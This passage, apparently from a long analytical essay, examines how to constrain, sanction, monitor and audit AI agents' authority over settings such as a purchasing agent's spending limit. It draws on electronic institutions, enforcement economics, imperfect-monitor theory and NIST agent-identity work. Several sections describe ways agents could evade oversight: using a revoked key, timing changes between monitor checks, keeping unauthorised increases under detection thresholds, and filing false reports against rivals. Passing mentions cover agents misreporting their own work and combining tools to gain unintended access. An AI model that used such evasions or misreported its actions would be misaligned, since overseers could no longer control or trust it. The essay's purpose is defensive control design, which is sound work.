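       remove permitted(order(P, y)) where y ≤ x
```

Here `order(P, y)` is an order for *y* euros that P sends without approval, and *t* is the time when the grant expires. The first rule adapts the one for buyers with too little credit. The second turns M's decision into a permission in the scene where P places its orders, much as a winning bid creates an obligation in the settlement scene. It also removes the facts that triggered it, because otherwise it would fire again in the next round and restore a permission that had already expired. The third is the expiry rule, which removes the higher permission but leaves P's ordinary permission up to 1,000 euros, since that is a separate fact.

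Suppose P requests a limit of 5,000 euros until noon on Friday. O tries to grant it, but O's governor finds the prohibition and rejects the message, so the request stays pending. M then grants it. On Thursday P orders a machine from B for 3,000 euros, and P's governor lets the order through without approval. If P tries to place the same order on Friday afternoon, the governor rejects it, even if P's own notes still give the limit as 5,000. The governor uses the limit in the institution's state, which P can ask its governor about but cannot edit.

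### When two messages arrive together

Timing can still cause trouble. In García-Camino's thesis, the institution collects the agents' messages for a while and then applies its rules to all of them in one round. It tests the rules' conditions against the state at the start of that round. If M revokes the grant and P sends a 3,000-euro order in the same round, the order is still within the limit when the institution tests it, and both messages take effect. Alpha can shorten the rounds, which makes this less likely but still possible. Alternatively, it can have the institution hold large orders for one more round before accepting them.

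A similar clash occurs if M grants a request and M's deputy refuses it in the same round. The scene is still pending for both messages, so both take effect and the scene ends up both raised and closed. García-Camino noticed this defect in his own language and designed a successor with a type of rule that can prevent specified combinations, though someone still has to think of which combinations to specify.

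Each governor also has information only about its own agent. Suppose Alpha lets its purchasing agents spend a combined 20,000 euros a day. P's governor has a record of P's orders but not of the other agents' orders. García-Camino points out that governors cannot enforce such shared rules on their own, while a single rule engine for all agents may become a bottleneck. He proposes rule engines at several levels, so that P's governor can enforce P's individual limit and a higher-level engine can enforce the shared budget.

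### Checking the norms before launch

*Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) presents a method for finding contradictions in an institution's norms before any agent runs into them. The method uses two kinds of norm. An integrity norm forbids a combination of messages, and an obligation requires certain messages to follow others. An institution is consistent if at least one complete run breaks no integrity norm and leaves no obligation unfulfilled.

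The program chooses a path through the scenes, fills in the variables in its messages, such as names and amounts, and checks the result against the norms. In general, no program is guaranteed to finish such a search. If every variable has finitely many possible values, the search always ends and finds a compliant run whenever one exists, but it may take exponential time. A run of three messages with four variables each and ten values per variable can be filled in 10¹² ways, although standard techniques can rule out many of them early.

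An institution can pass the test with a single compliant run even if its norms conflict. Suppose one norm obliges P to report the price of every purchase above 1,000 euros to M, and another forbids P to disclose Beta's prices to anybody. P cannot buy anything from Beta for 3,000 euros without breaking one of them. The institution still passes because M can refuse the request, and then P buys nothing and breaks no norm. To find the conflict, Alpha has to test a version of the institution in which M grants the request and P buys from Beta.

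Alpha can also use the method to check whether O can exceed its authority, which goes beyond what Esteva and colleagues did with it. The designer puts the 1,000-euro condition on the arrow for grants and replaces all the norms with a single artificial one, under which every request obliges O to grant more than 1,000 euros. Every complete run of the scene starts with a request, so a run can comply only if O makes a grant that it should be unable to make. If the program searches all the possibilities and finds no compliant run, O has no way to make such a grant in this scene. The test does not cover an administrator who edits the institution's files, because the model does not include that action.

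### Two other ways to organise the agents

MOISE+ starts from the organisation rather than the conversation. García-Camino's survey describes its predecessor, MOISE, in which a designer specifies roles, groups and links between roles. A link can let one agent communicate with another, have authority over it, or know of it. Each role has missions, which list the goals, plans, actions and resources open to it, and an agent may be obliged or permitted to carry out a mission. Anything outside its missions is forbidden. MOISE built obligations into the agents' code, whereas MOISE+ lets agents violate them.

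This suits the relations among M, O and P well, since the model can represent authority links from M to O and from O to P, and P's task of buying chairs. An authority link alone does not specify which message raises P's limit, how high, or until when, so Alpha would still need something like the scene above.

OCeAN is a model for specifying what its designers call artificial institutions. Like Artikis and Sergot's work, it separates power from permission, as Fornara and colleagues explain. It can therefore directly represent M's form during the spending freeze.

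MANET, an extension of OCeAN, places such institutions in nested spaces that agents can enter and leave. For example, a marketplace can contain several auctions, each with its own rules. The designer has to specify which events have consequences beyond their own space, because a marketplace may need to bar some of its members from bidding in a particular auction. Alpha would face the same task if it put limits in one space and orders in another, since M's revocation must reach the space where P spends the money. When Fornara and colleagues compared the systems, OCeAN and MANET could not check an institution's formal properties before launch, whereas ISLANDER could at least check its structure. Alpha would therefore have to choose between OCeAN and MANET's better model of valid but forbidden changes and ISLANDER's better tools for finding mistakes in advance.

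### Acts outside the channel

P and B can still e-mail each other without going through a governor. Noriega accepts this and treats agreements and misconduct outside the institution as, in principle, outside its scope. An auditor may find that hard to accept, because anyone who wants to get around P's limit has good reason to avoid the official channel.

In the fish market, buyers can whisper to each other, but the auction house holds the fish and releases a box only after the buyer has paid. Alpha can likewise keep its payment credentials inside the institution and give P none. If O then writes 5,000 into P's configuration file, no money moves, because the payment service reads the limit from the institution's state.

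ANTE, another system in the comparison by Fornara and colleagues, takes a different approach to acts that the institution cannot control. It lets agents interact freely and gives certain trusted parties the power to report deliveries, payments and other events, which then become institutional facts. For instance, a bank could report that Alpha has paid Beta. The institution has no record of outside events that nobody reports, and its records of the others are only as reliable as the parties who report them.

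These replies cover acts that need money, goods or a change in the recorded limit, but not persuasion. For example, B can convince P by e-mail that it urgently needs a limit of 5,000 euros, and M will receive only a well-argued request.

### Messages nobody foresaw

The designer of a scene has to list every message that could matter, and Noriega says that the conventions of a standard institution cannot change without a new specification. He doubts that such a strict design would suit medical protocols, because doctors have to deal with unforeseen cases. The same problem arises in bargaining. If B offers free delivery in exchange for early payment and the scene has no message for this, P cannot accept, even if the deal is good.

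Some systems loosen this restriction. Fornara and colleagues report that the institution's own agents can create new scenes from existing designs while the system is running. ANTE goes further and lets agents negotiate contracts that create new norms during operation. Default rules, modelled on those in contract law, fill gaps in a contract unless the parties override them. For P and B, this would be much more practical than a fixed list of everything they may say to each other.

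The objection is weaker for a scene that adjusts limits, because Alpha only needs to foresee the few ways in which a limit may change, not the whole negotiation. P and B could bargain in ordinary language and still have no message that raises the limit. But the scene's vocabulary can be too small. M may want to let P spend 5,000 euros on just one machine from Beta, but the scene above only has a message for granting a general limit. M must then either refuse a sensible purchase or give P more freedom than intended, and a busy manager may well do the latter. Alpha should therefore let a grant name a supplier and a purpose, so that M can approve one purchase without raising the limit for others.

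## Enforcement: blocking, sanctions and the limits of written authority

When O tries to grant P a limit of 5,000 euros, O's governor rejects the message and nothing changes. This is regimentation, a form of enforcement that makes a forbidden act impossible or without effect. Alpha could instead let the grant through, detect it later and impose a sanction, which is a penalty for the violation.

In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006) compare three games of chess with the same rules to show that how rules are enforced affects more than the number of violations. In the first, a chess program accepts only legal moves, so a player cannot cheat. In the second, a referee notices and punishes every illegal move, but a player can still make one on purpose, perhaps to distract the opponent. In the third, the referee sometimes misses illegal moves, so a player who never cheats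 also earns some trust.

Sanctions require extra norms. Besides the substantive norm, which states what the institution wants, there must be a check norm, which requires somebody to look for violations, and a reaction norm, which specifies the response. Alpha's might be:

- **Substantive norm.** O must not raise P's limit above 1,000 euros.
- **Check norm.** The auditor must compare P's limit with the signed forms every week.
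- **Reaction norm.** M must suspend O's powers for a month after a violation.

The auditor may skip the check and M may forget the suspension, so these norms may need enforcement too. Human institutions have several levels of enforcement and ignore violations at the last one. Grossi and colleagues think one level is enough for an electronic institution, because its designer programs the checking agents and can rely on them. They add that this reasoning would no longer hold if an institution hired outside agents as enforcers. It would also be doubtful if Alpha gave the weekly comparison to a learned agent, since no programmer wrote that agent's decision rules.

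### When to block and when to punish

Blocking, or regimentation, has drawbacks. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that prevents the delivery of damaged parcels by making every courier wait while the customer opens the box, which requires every customer to be at home. King adds that regimentation assumes somebody can build the barrier and leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) notes that it also reduces the agents' autonomy, because they can no longer choose to break the rule and accept the consequences.

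The arguments in these works suggest treating increases and decreases in a limit differently, though none of the works is about changing an agent's autonomy. Alpha should usually block unauthorised increases, since a bad purchase tends to cost more than a late one. Decreases are more like the emergency brake on a train, which any passenger can pull, with a fine for misuse. Alpha could let O, the auditor or any buyer in the department cut P's limit at once, and penalise those who do it without good reason.

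Two kinds of increase still call for sanctions. One depends on judgement. Software can check that M signed the form, but it can't easily check that M had a good business reason, so Alpha has to review M's decisions afterwards. The other is made in an emergency. If a pipe bursts on a Saturday night and nobody can reach M, Alpha may want O to be able to raise P's limit to 2,000 euros for an hour and explain why on Monday.

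### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose Alpha credits O's budget for every order that P completes on time, and an unauthorised increase in P's limit would earn O 400 euros. An agent that weighs costs against benefits will obey the rule only if

*p* · *s* > *g*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *s* the sanction and *g* the gain. If the auditor catches one violation in five, *s* must exceed 400 / 0.2 = 2,000 euros. At a detection rate of 5%, it must exceed 8,000.

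Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) encyclopedia entry on the economics of enforcement, *Law, public enforcement of*, bases the fine on the harm instead of the gain. If *h* is the harm, a fine of *h*/*p* makes the expected fine equal to the harm, so people break the rule only when they gain more than others lose. If O's increase did 300 euros of harm, the fine would be 1,500 euros and O would go ahead. This approach makes less sense for changes of authority than for some other rules, because Alpha cannot estimate the harm until P has spent the money.

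Mistakes push the sanction up. Let the auditor wrongly clear 10% of the violators it examines and wrongly condemn 5% of the innocent. The condition becomes

*p* · *s* · (1 − 0.10 − 0.05) > *g*

and the sanction must exceed about 2,353 euros. Condemning the innocent weakens deterrence because O then risks a sanction even if it obeys, so it has less to gain from obeying.

Alpha can also encourage O to confess. With a sanction of 2,500 euros and a detection rate of 20%, O's expected cost is 500 euros. If Alpha charges 490 euros to an agent that reports itself, a violator can expect to pay less by confessing, but the violation still costs more than the 400 euros it earns. Polinsky and Shavell point out that early reports can also limit the damage. At Alpha, M could restore the old limit before P places an order.

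Unauthorised changes to autonomy settings are easier to detect than speeding or tax evasion, because software can compare every stored limit with the approved one each minute. If this raises the detection rate to 95%, a sanction of just over 421 euros is enough. The comparison shows that the two limits differ but not who changed one of them, and Alpha can only sanction a party it has identified.

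These calculations assume that O responds to expected costs. Kampik and colleagues call an agent norm-aware if it can decide whether to comply by considering its goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Many scripted agents cannot do this. If no rule in O's program mentions sanctions, raising a fine from 2,000 euros to 2 million will not change its choices. Grossi and colleagues warn that an agent that does understand sanctions may treat them as a price and pay when the violation is worth it. No sanction is therefore certain to deter every agent in an open system.

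### When agents report one another

Some violations leave no trace in Alpha's settings. For example, B might bargain with P outside the official channel. The institution may then have to rely on reports from other agents, which have their own interests.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested such reporting in three simulations where language-model agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Some of the bad ones were models further trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Under the simplest mechanism, one report was enough to remove an agent.

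These bad agents used the mechanism against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others left fewer fish for them.

Having a small language model check each report before removing anyone improved the results in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. But an agent whose report failed the check could file another. Ye and Steinhardt then tried removing any agent that filed an unfounded report. This gave the best results in several cases, but in one it did worse than removing agents at random, because good agents make honest mistakes too.

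The most reliable mechanism gave each agent a reputation based on its past reports:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* · (1 + 2 + … + *n*))

Here *v* is the number of reports that passed the check, *n* the number that failed, and *k* the weight on failures. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. If *k* is 3, one false report lowers this to 1/3 and a second to 1/6. The system checks a target only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with one false report needs support from others. This mechanism came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

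The simulations treat every agent as either good or bad, and no agent attacks the checking model directly, as a determined cheat might. The result still matters for Alpha if its purchasing agents share a budget. P could gain by getting a rival's limit cut, so a report should lead to a check and never directly to a lower limit.

### Who pays when the agent owns nothing

O has a budget but no money of its own. If Alpha fines O 2,000 euros, the money just moves from one of Alpha's accounts to another.

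Polinsky and Shavell discuss the same problem with employees who cannot pay. If the law fines only the employee, employer and employee together escape part of the fine. The employer should therefore pay it, or at least the part that the employee can't. Similarly, a marketplace could fine Beta for what B does, to give Beta a reason to monitor or redesign B. Grossi and colleagues see sanctions on simple agents largely as an incentive for the developer. Inside Alpha, the cost has to reach someone who can do something about O, perhaps by reducing M's bonus. Reducing it is fair only if M could have prevented the violation.

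Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that holding principals liable will not be enough, because a principal may be bankrupt, abroad or hard to find. Even a careful and solvent principal cannot watch every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of delegating. They propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power and could act only through a secure digital certificate, so that a court could trace each act to the corporation and its owners. A court could also take the corporation's assets. The agents would need those assets for their own goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to avoid illegal acts.

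This reasoning works only for agents with fairly stable goals that money helps them reach. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to favour such agents in the long run, since badly run A-corps would lose their resources, but that would do little for the people those A-corps harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a more modest proposal, a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance that an agent must have to cover any damage it causes. In Roman law, a peculium was property that a master let a slave manage.

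Deposits are simpler still. A marketplace could require a deposit of 2,500 euros from Beta before B may bargain, and deduct fines from it. At a detection rate of 20%, the threat of losing the whole deposit would deter B from violations worth up to 500 euros, but not from one worth 5,000.

Alpha can also withdraw some of the agent's autonomy. Suspending O's power over P's limit may deter O, if O cares about keeping that power. It also incapacitates O by removing the opportunity to repeat the violation, which helps even if no sanction could deter O. Polinsky and Shavell compare this kind of sanction to the loss of a driving licence. The proper length of the suspension depends on how dangerous the offender is, not on the chance of detection, so Alpha would not have to multiply it by five even though it catches only one violation in five.

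But suspending O's power in Alpha's rulebook doesn't incapacitate O if O can still change the limit, just as a driver who has lost a licence can still start the car.

### Two separate layers

*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, October 2026) provides a way to find such gaps before a system goes live. Its model uses separate layers to describe what agents can do and what authority they have.

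The operational layer is a Petri net, a standard diagram of a process. It consists of places, which hold tokens, and actions, which take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. An action can happen only when its input places hold enough tokens. For example, selling a box of goods requires a "goods" token and uses it up. Each action also has a list of agents. An agent can perform the action when it is on the list and the necessary tokens are in place.

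The institutional layer is a record of powers and duties. Each power or duty belongs to one agent and covers one or more actions. A policy updates the record with rules of the form "when this action happens, add or delete that power or duty".

Marino and colleagues call a system aligned if two conditions hold in every state it can reach:

1. Whenever an agent is able to perform an action, it holds a power that covers the action.
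2. Whenever an agent holds a power or duty, it can perform a matching action now or in some possible future.

Condition 1 fails when no power backs an ability, and condition 2 fails when the holder of a power or duty can no longer exercise or fulfil it. If M is locked out of the system for a weekend, neither condition fails, because M can exercise the power again on Monday. If Alpha permanently deletes M's account but leaves M's power in the rulebook, condition 2 fails.

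### The broker who can still sell

The paper's example is loosely based on a real dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. An owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them on the owner's behalf. If the broker becomes insolvent, a creditor may seize the goods.

At the start there are tokens for the goods and for an active mandate. The owner's instruction adds a third token, and the broker can sell only when all three are present. The record starts with the owner's powers to instruct and to terminate the mandate, the broker's power to sell, and the creditor's power to put the broker into bankruptcy. The policy then works as follows:

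| Action | Who can perform it | Added to the record | Deleted from the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct | Owner | Broker's duty to sell | Owner's power to instruct |
| Sell | Broker | Nothing | Broker's duty to sell |
| Terminate | Owner | Nothing | Broker's power to sell, owner's power to terminate |
| Bankrupt | Creditor | Creditor's power to seize | Broker's power to sell, creditor's power to bankrupt |
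| Seize | Creditor | Nothing | Creditor's power to seize |

The rules look reasonable one by one, but different sequences of actions lead to different defects.

If the owner instructs the broker and the creditor then puts the broker into bankruptcy, the policy deletes the broker's power to sell. But the goods are still in the shop, and the mandate token remains because only termination removes it. The broker can therefore still sell the goods without authority.

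If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker can't sell anything, but the record still contains its duty to sell. If the broker sells the goods before any bankruptcy, it keeps a power to sell goods it no longer has. All three defects are in the design before anybody misbehaves. A list of obligations and violations would not reveal them all.

### What a change of policy cannot do

Marino and colleagues prove a lemma that no change to the policy alters what any agent is able to do, so writing a better policy cannot solve the problem of the bankrupt broker.

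Consider any sequence of actions that the Petri net allows, with the record updated after each action according to the policy. No rule in the policy can stop the next action, so the whole sequence remains possible. A different policy would change the entries in the record, but not which sequences are possible or where they leave the tokens. Ability depends only on the tokens and on the lists of who can perform each action, so it is the same under every policy.

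Their theorem applies this to the two ways of repairing an unbacked ability, which are taking the ability away and granting the missing power. Taking the ability away requires changing the operational system, because by the lemma no policy change can do it. Granting the power requires only a new rule, but that rule would make the broker's sale legitimate just because the broker is able to make it. Marino and colleagues therefore accept only repairs that remove something, unless there is an independent reason to expand an agent's authority. Removing outdated powers and duties, by contrast, requires only a rule that deletes them at the right moment.

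They repair the consignment by hand. Bankruptcy now uses up the mandate token, so a bankrupt broker can no longer sell. The owner can give instructions only while the mandate is active. New rules delete the leftover powers and duties once the goods are sold, the mandate ends or the broker goes bankrupt. The repaired system must still allow a sale, a termination and a seizure, because otherwise a system in which nobody can do anything would pass the test. Finding such repairs automatically is left for future work.

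One could object that the lemma is true by construction, since it follows almost directly from Marino and colleagues' decision that no rule in the policy could block an action. In an electronic institution, deleting a permission from the institution's state does block the agent, because its governor consults that state. But the governor is software, and in this model both it and the entry it reads belong to the operational layer. In practice, the lemma means that a rule restrains an agent only where somebody has built a mechanism that consults it, so Alpha has to check that this mechanism exists for each rule it relies on.

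### Revoking O's power while O keeps the key

Marino and colleagues do not discuss spending limits, but O's power over P's limit fits their model well. Suppose M has given O the power to raise the limit and a secret key that Alpha's configuration server accepts. On Wednesday M revokes the power, and a rule deletes it from the record. O still has the key on Thursday, so it can still raise the limit, though it no longer has the authority to do so.

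By the lemma, M cannot affect O's ability by adding an explicit prohibition, increasing the sanction or sending everyone a memo. To remove that ability, M has to make the server reject the key. In the Petri net, revocation would use up a token that stands for O's valid key, just as bankruptcy uses up the mandate in the repaired consignment.

In a real firm, the server and the rulebook may be separate systems that do not change at the same instant. When O loses a power, it is safer to cancel its key before changing the rulebook. For a few minutes O will have a power it can't exercise, and at worst its requests will fail. If the rulebook changes first, O will still be able to use the key after losing the power, and it may do so. When M grants a power, the rulebook should be changed before the key is issued.

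The analysis also depends on a complete list of who can do what. O may have copied its key to a helper, or may be able to issue itself a new one through another tool. If the designer leaves these routes out of the Petri net, the test will not detect them. Marino and colleagues cite a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that agents with tools for one task may combine those tools' effects to gain access nobody intended.

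### Unauthorised acts that update the record

Suppose O uses its key on Thursday to set P's limit to 5,000 euros. Under Artikis's effect rule, the limit in force stays at 1,000 because O has no power to change it. In the model by Marino and colleagues, the policy updates the record whether or not the agent had the power to act. If a rule grants P authority to place orders up to the new amount when the limit is raised, P gets that authority. The model uses O's lack of power only to classify the act as illegitimate, and does not settle whether such an act achieves its intended institutional effect.

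An unauthorised act can therefore leave the system in a state that shows no defect. Suppose O's key works only once. After using it, O can no longer raise the limit, and P has both the ability and a recorded power to spend 5,000 euros. Every ability now has a matching power. Marino and colleagues classify a sequence of actions by its final state, so this one counts as aligned if nothing else is wrong. The defect existed one step earlier, when O had a working key but no power to raise the limit. Testing every state the system can reach would find it, but testing only the current settings would not.

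The model with unconditional updates accurately describes much ordinary software, which accepts a change from anyone with a valid key, so it is useful for finding faults in existing systems. Under Artikis's rule, the server should check the sender's power before changing the limit. Alpha can build that check into the server as an executable guard, which researchers have also tried on language-model agents. O's old key can then no longer be used to change the limit, even if nobody remembers to cancel it.

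A guard of this kind works because the limit is only an entry in Alpha's records, and Alpha decides what changes it. The broker's sale is different because even if a court declares it void, the buyer may already have left with the goods. Likewise, if P pays Beta 3,000 euros under an invalid limit, Alpha may not get its money back even if it declares the limit invalid. This is another reason not to give P Alpha's payment credentials.

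## Audit: establishing who changed a setting and by what authority

A guard on the server can stop O from using an old key, but an auditor usually arrives after the change. P's limit already stands at 5,000 euros. The auditor has to find out which act raised the limit, who performed it, and whether that party had the power and the permission to do so at the time. The auditor must also check that whoever granted the power was entitled to grant it. The current settings don't contain this information, but a program can derive it by applying Alpha's rules to a dated record of events.

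### Six log entries and five queries

Suppose Alpha's log contains these entries about P:

| Entry | Time | Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 June, 09:00 | The director, D, appoints M as P's manager |
| 2 | 8 June, 10:00 | M gives O the power to raise P's limit to at most 5,000 euros |
| 3 | 10 June, 09:00 | D forbids all increases for the rest of June |
| 4 | 11 June, 14:00 | P submits a form to raise its own limit to 5,000 euros |
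| 5 | 11 June, 14:05 | O submits the same form |
| 6 | 12 June, 09:00 | M revokes O's power |

The program has to work out what was true at any past moment. The event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed in 1986, does this with one central rule: a fact holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event in between ended it. In simplified notation, with the performer first in each act, Alpha's program is:

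```
holds(F, t)  if  an act before t starts F,
                 and no later act before t ends F

appoint(D, X)       starts power to manage: manager(X)
empower(A, X, max)  starts power(X, max)  if holds(manager(A), now)
revoke(A, X)        ends power(X, max)    if holds(manager(A), now)
raise(A, v)         starts limit(v)       if holds(power(A, max), now), v ≤ max
freeze(D)           starts frozen

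permitted(raise(A, v), t)  if  not holds(frozen, t)
```

Here "now" is the time of the act, and a new limit replaces the old one. A full version would also include M's own power to raise the limit. The auditor can then run five queries:

| What the auditor must establish | Query | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which act caused the rise? | Which entry starts `limit(5,000)`? | Entry 5 |
| Who performed it? | Who is the performer in entry 5? | O |
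| Did O have the power then? | `holds(power(O, max), 11 June 14:05)` | Yes, up to 5,000 euros, from entry 2 |
| Did O have permission? | `permitted(raise(O, 5,000), 11 June 14:05)` | No, because of entry 3 |
| Was M entitled to empower O? | `holds(manager(M), 8 June 10:00)` | Yes, from entry 1 |

The limit of 5,000 euros is in force, but O broke a rule by setting it. P had no power over its own limit, so entry 4 had no effect, though a hurried reader of the log might blame P because its form came first. The program does not verify D's authority, so the auditor still has to check D's appointment in the board's minutes.

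If the stored number is 5,000 but the first query finds no entry that put that limit into effect, somebody changed the number outside the official procedure, and the auditor should check the file's access records.

### Errors in the log

The program treats anything missing from the log as something that never happened. If somebody deletes entry 3, O's forbidden act looks permitted. Late entries can also cause errors. If M revoked O's power by telephone at 13:00 on 11 June and a clerk logged the revocation the next morning, the program would wrongly show that O still had the power at 14:05. Each entry therefore needs to record both when the act happened and when it was logged.

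A log can also record acts that never took effect. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes such a case on a commercial AI platform. When a user entered a shared workspace, the software was supposed to restrict the session to that workspace. Sometimes this step failed, with no attacker involved, but the software still reported success. The user then worked without the restriction, while the audit record showed a delegation of authority that did not exist. The engineers fixed the fault by refusing entry whenever the restriction failed.

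Alpha's server should write an entry only after it has changed the limit. It should not rely on O's account of the change, since agents sometimes misreport their own work.

### What a monitor cannot tell apart

An accurate log may still leave out the fact that matters. In 2013, Nils Bulling, Mehdi Dastani and Max Knobbout analysed monitors by asking which runs of a system look the same to them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, start from single states instead. Their monitor can put a fixed set of yes-or-no queries to each state. Two states look the same if they give the same answers to every query, and two runs look the same if their states match one by one. For a run *r* and a norm *n*:

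monitor detects a violation on *r* ⇔ every run that looks like *r* violates *n*

If every run that looks like *r* to the monitor complies with the norm, the monitor can clear *r*. If some comply and others don't, its verdict is "undefined". A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never gives that verdict.

Now suppose that only M may raise P's limit, and that Alpha's monitor reads the limit but not the name of the requester.

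| Run | What happens | Monitor's readings | Complies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nobody changes the limit | 1,000, then 1,000 | Yes |
| 2 | M raises the limit | 1,000, then 5,000 | Yes |
| 3 | O raises the limit | 1,000, then 5,000 | No |

The monitor can clear the first run, but its verdict on the other two is undefined. Reading the number more often or more precisely would not help, because M and O produce the same number.

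The monitor can distinguish the two runs with one extra yes-or-no query, "Did M make the latest change?", because the answer is yes after M's increase and no after O's. One such answer is the least information that could separate them. But a "no" doesn't show whether O or P raised the limit, so Alpha still needs the requester's name before it can impose a sanction.

The theory also assumes that the monitor observes every state. If Alpha's monitor ran only at midnight, O could raise the limit at noon, let P spend the money and restore the old limit by evening.

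### Settling for a norm that the monitor can check

Extra observation may cost too much. Alechina and colleagues give the example of installing cameras along the whole of a long motorway. They propose replacing the norm with an approximation that the monitor can check perfectly. Every run that violates the approximation must also violate the original norm, so the monitor misses some offenders but never flags a compliant agent. The best approximation misses the fewest offenders.

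In one example, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 miles per hour and the limit is 60. The camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. The best approximation of the limit that it can enforce forbids 80, so cars travelling at 70 go undetected.

The same method works much less well for P's limit. M has the power to set any limit up to 10,000 euros, so a monitor that can't identify the requester can detect a violation with certainty only if the stored limit exceeds 10,000. The best approximation is therefore "the stored limit must not exceed 10,000 euros", which would catch an increase to 50,000 but miss O's increase to 5,000. Approximation isn't worthwhile here because it would give up most of the norm to save one field in the log.

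The gap may also grow once agents learn about it. Alechina and colleagues point out that agents that can reason about norms need to know which norms are really in force before deciding whether to comply. An agent that knows this can keep every unauthorised increase just below 10,000 euros.

Alpha could instead raise an alarm at every increase. Alechina and colleagues rule this out because they want to penalise violators, and some alarms would be about M's legitimate changes. It is still a sensible stopgap if an alarm only prompts somebody to look for M's signed form, since limits probably rise too rarely for this to be much work.

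### Whose name is in the log

Recording the requester helps only if the recorded name is correct. If M lets O use M's password, the server records M as the requester in both runs, so the runs look the same again.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people often share their own credentials with agents. Others give agents long-lived keys, which don't identify who is using them and are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Credentials should be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only for a particular service. Some existing protocols also require the sender to prove possession of a secret key, so a thief can't use a copied token without the key.

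The post also warns against asking people for approval too often, because they start clicking "allow" without reading. In comments to NIST, two industry coalitions asked for records that distinguish human intent from an agent's execution, as Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

These publications accompany the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Twelve days earlier, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had released a concept paper made up largely of questions, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The questions include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. NIST's call for comments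 (2026) also covered auditing and non-repudiation, meaning that a party can't credibly deny its own act later.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for November. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing access tokens to attackers. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The centre has also released a summary of the comments and takes feedback on a rolling basis through the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". Galluzzo's talk summary still describes the project to demonstrate these methods as a planned one.

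This work should make it easier to establish who performed an act. It helps less with establishing where that party's authority came from, because a valid token shows what its issuer allowed, not whether the issuer was entitled to allow it. The project also excludes external agents from untrusted sources for now, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. From Alpha's point of view, B is such an agent.

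### Authority that gets lost on the way

Even with separate identities, the log may name only the last agent in a chain. Suppose M asks O to arrange a higher limit so that P can buy one machine from Beta. O passes the job to a helper, which submits the form from its own account. The log then contains the helper's name and a new general limit, but not M's name or the restriction to one machine.

Authorization propagation is Tallam's name for the wider problem of keeping authority within its proper bounds as agents delegate work, retrieve data and combine results. Besides a check at each step, the system needs a record from which a reviewer can reconstruct who started the work and with what authority, which agent delegated what to whom, which data each agent used, and how the results were combined. Tallam also wants this record to be self-contained, so that the reviewer need not rerun the work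 or consult the current permissions, which may have changed.

Sunil Prakash's proposal, one of those Tallam surveys, attaches the record to the authority itself. Each agent passes on a token and can add restrictions to it but can't remove any. In the example, M's token would limit the increase to one machine, and the helper could not drop that condition. The versions for longer chains use rules written in Datalog, a logic-programming language, so they could have much the same form as the auditor's program. In Prakash's tests, checking a token took 0.049 milliseconds, and the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

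Such tokens could also let B check that P has authority for a 3,000-euro order without seeing the rest of Alpha's rules. Beta would still have to trust Alpha about M's own authority.

The auditor also needs to know both when P placed its order and when each supplier last checked P's authority. Suppose P places two orders a minute with a token that is valid for an hour, and M revokes P's authority just after the token is issued. If suppliers check only the expiry time, P can place up to 120 more orders. Tallam cites work by Vladyslav Parakhin that instead limits the number of uses between checks. If P has to renew its token after every ten orders, it can place at most ten after the revocation, however fast it works.

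### Violations that no single log reveals

Suppose Alpha forbids raising P's limit at a supplier's request. Alpha's log shows that O raised the limit at 14:05, which O had the power to do. Beta's log shows that at 13:50 B offered O a discount if P could place larger orders, which is a normal sales practice. Only someone who has both entries can detect the violation.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call this a context-fragmented violation, in which each act looks acceptable to the agent performing it but the acts together break a rule. In their main example, a research agent records a bug fix in a secret project called Titan, and a marketing agent then announces the fix in an email to customers, with no information that the name is confidential. Wu and Gong prove that no check limited to one department's information can reliably detect such a violation, because a harmless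 sequence of acts could look identical from inside that department. The proof uses the same idea as the theory of monitors.

Their remedy gives each agent a companion program that intercepts its messages and attaches a signed token to them. The token records where the information came from and what restrictions apply, so a restriction still applies even if a language model rewrites "Titan bug fix" as "improved stability". Before a risky act, the companion program can query the department the information came from, which returns only true or false.

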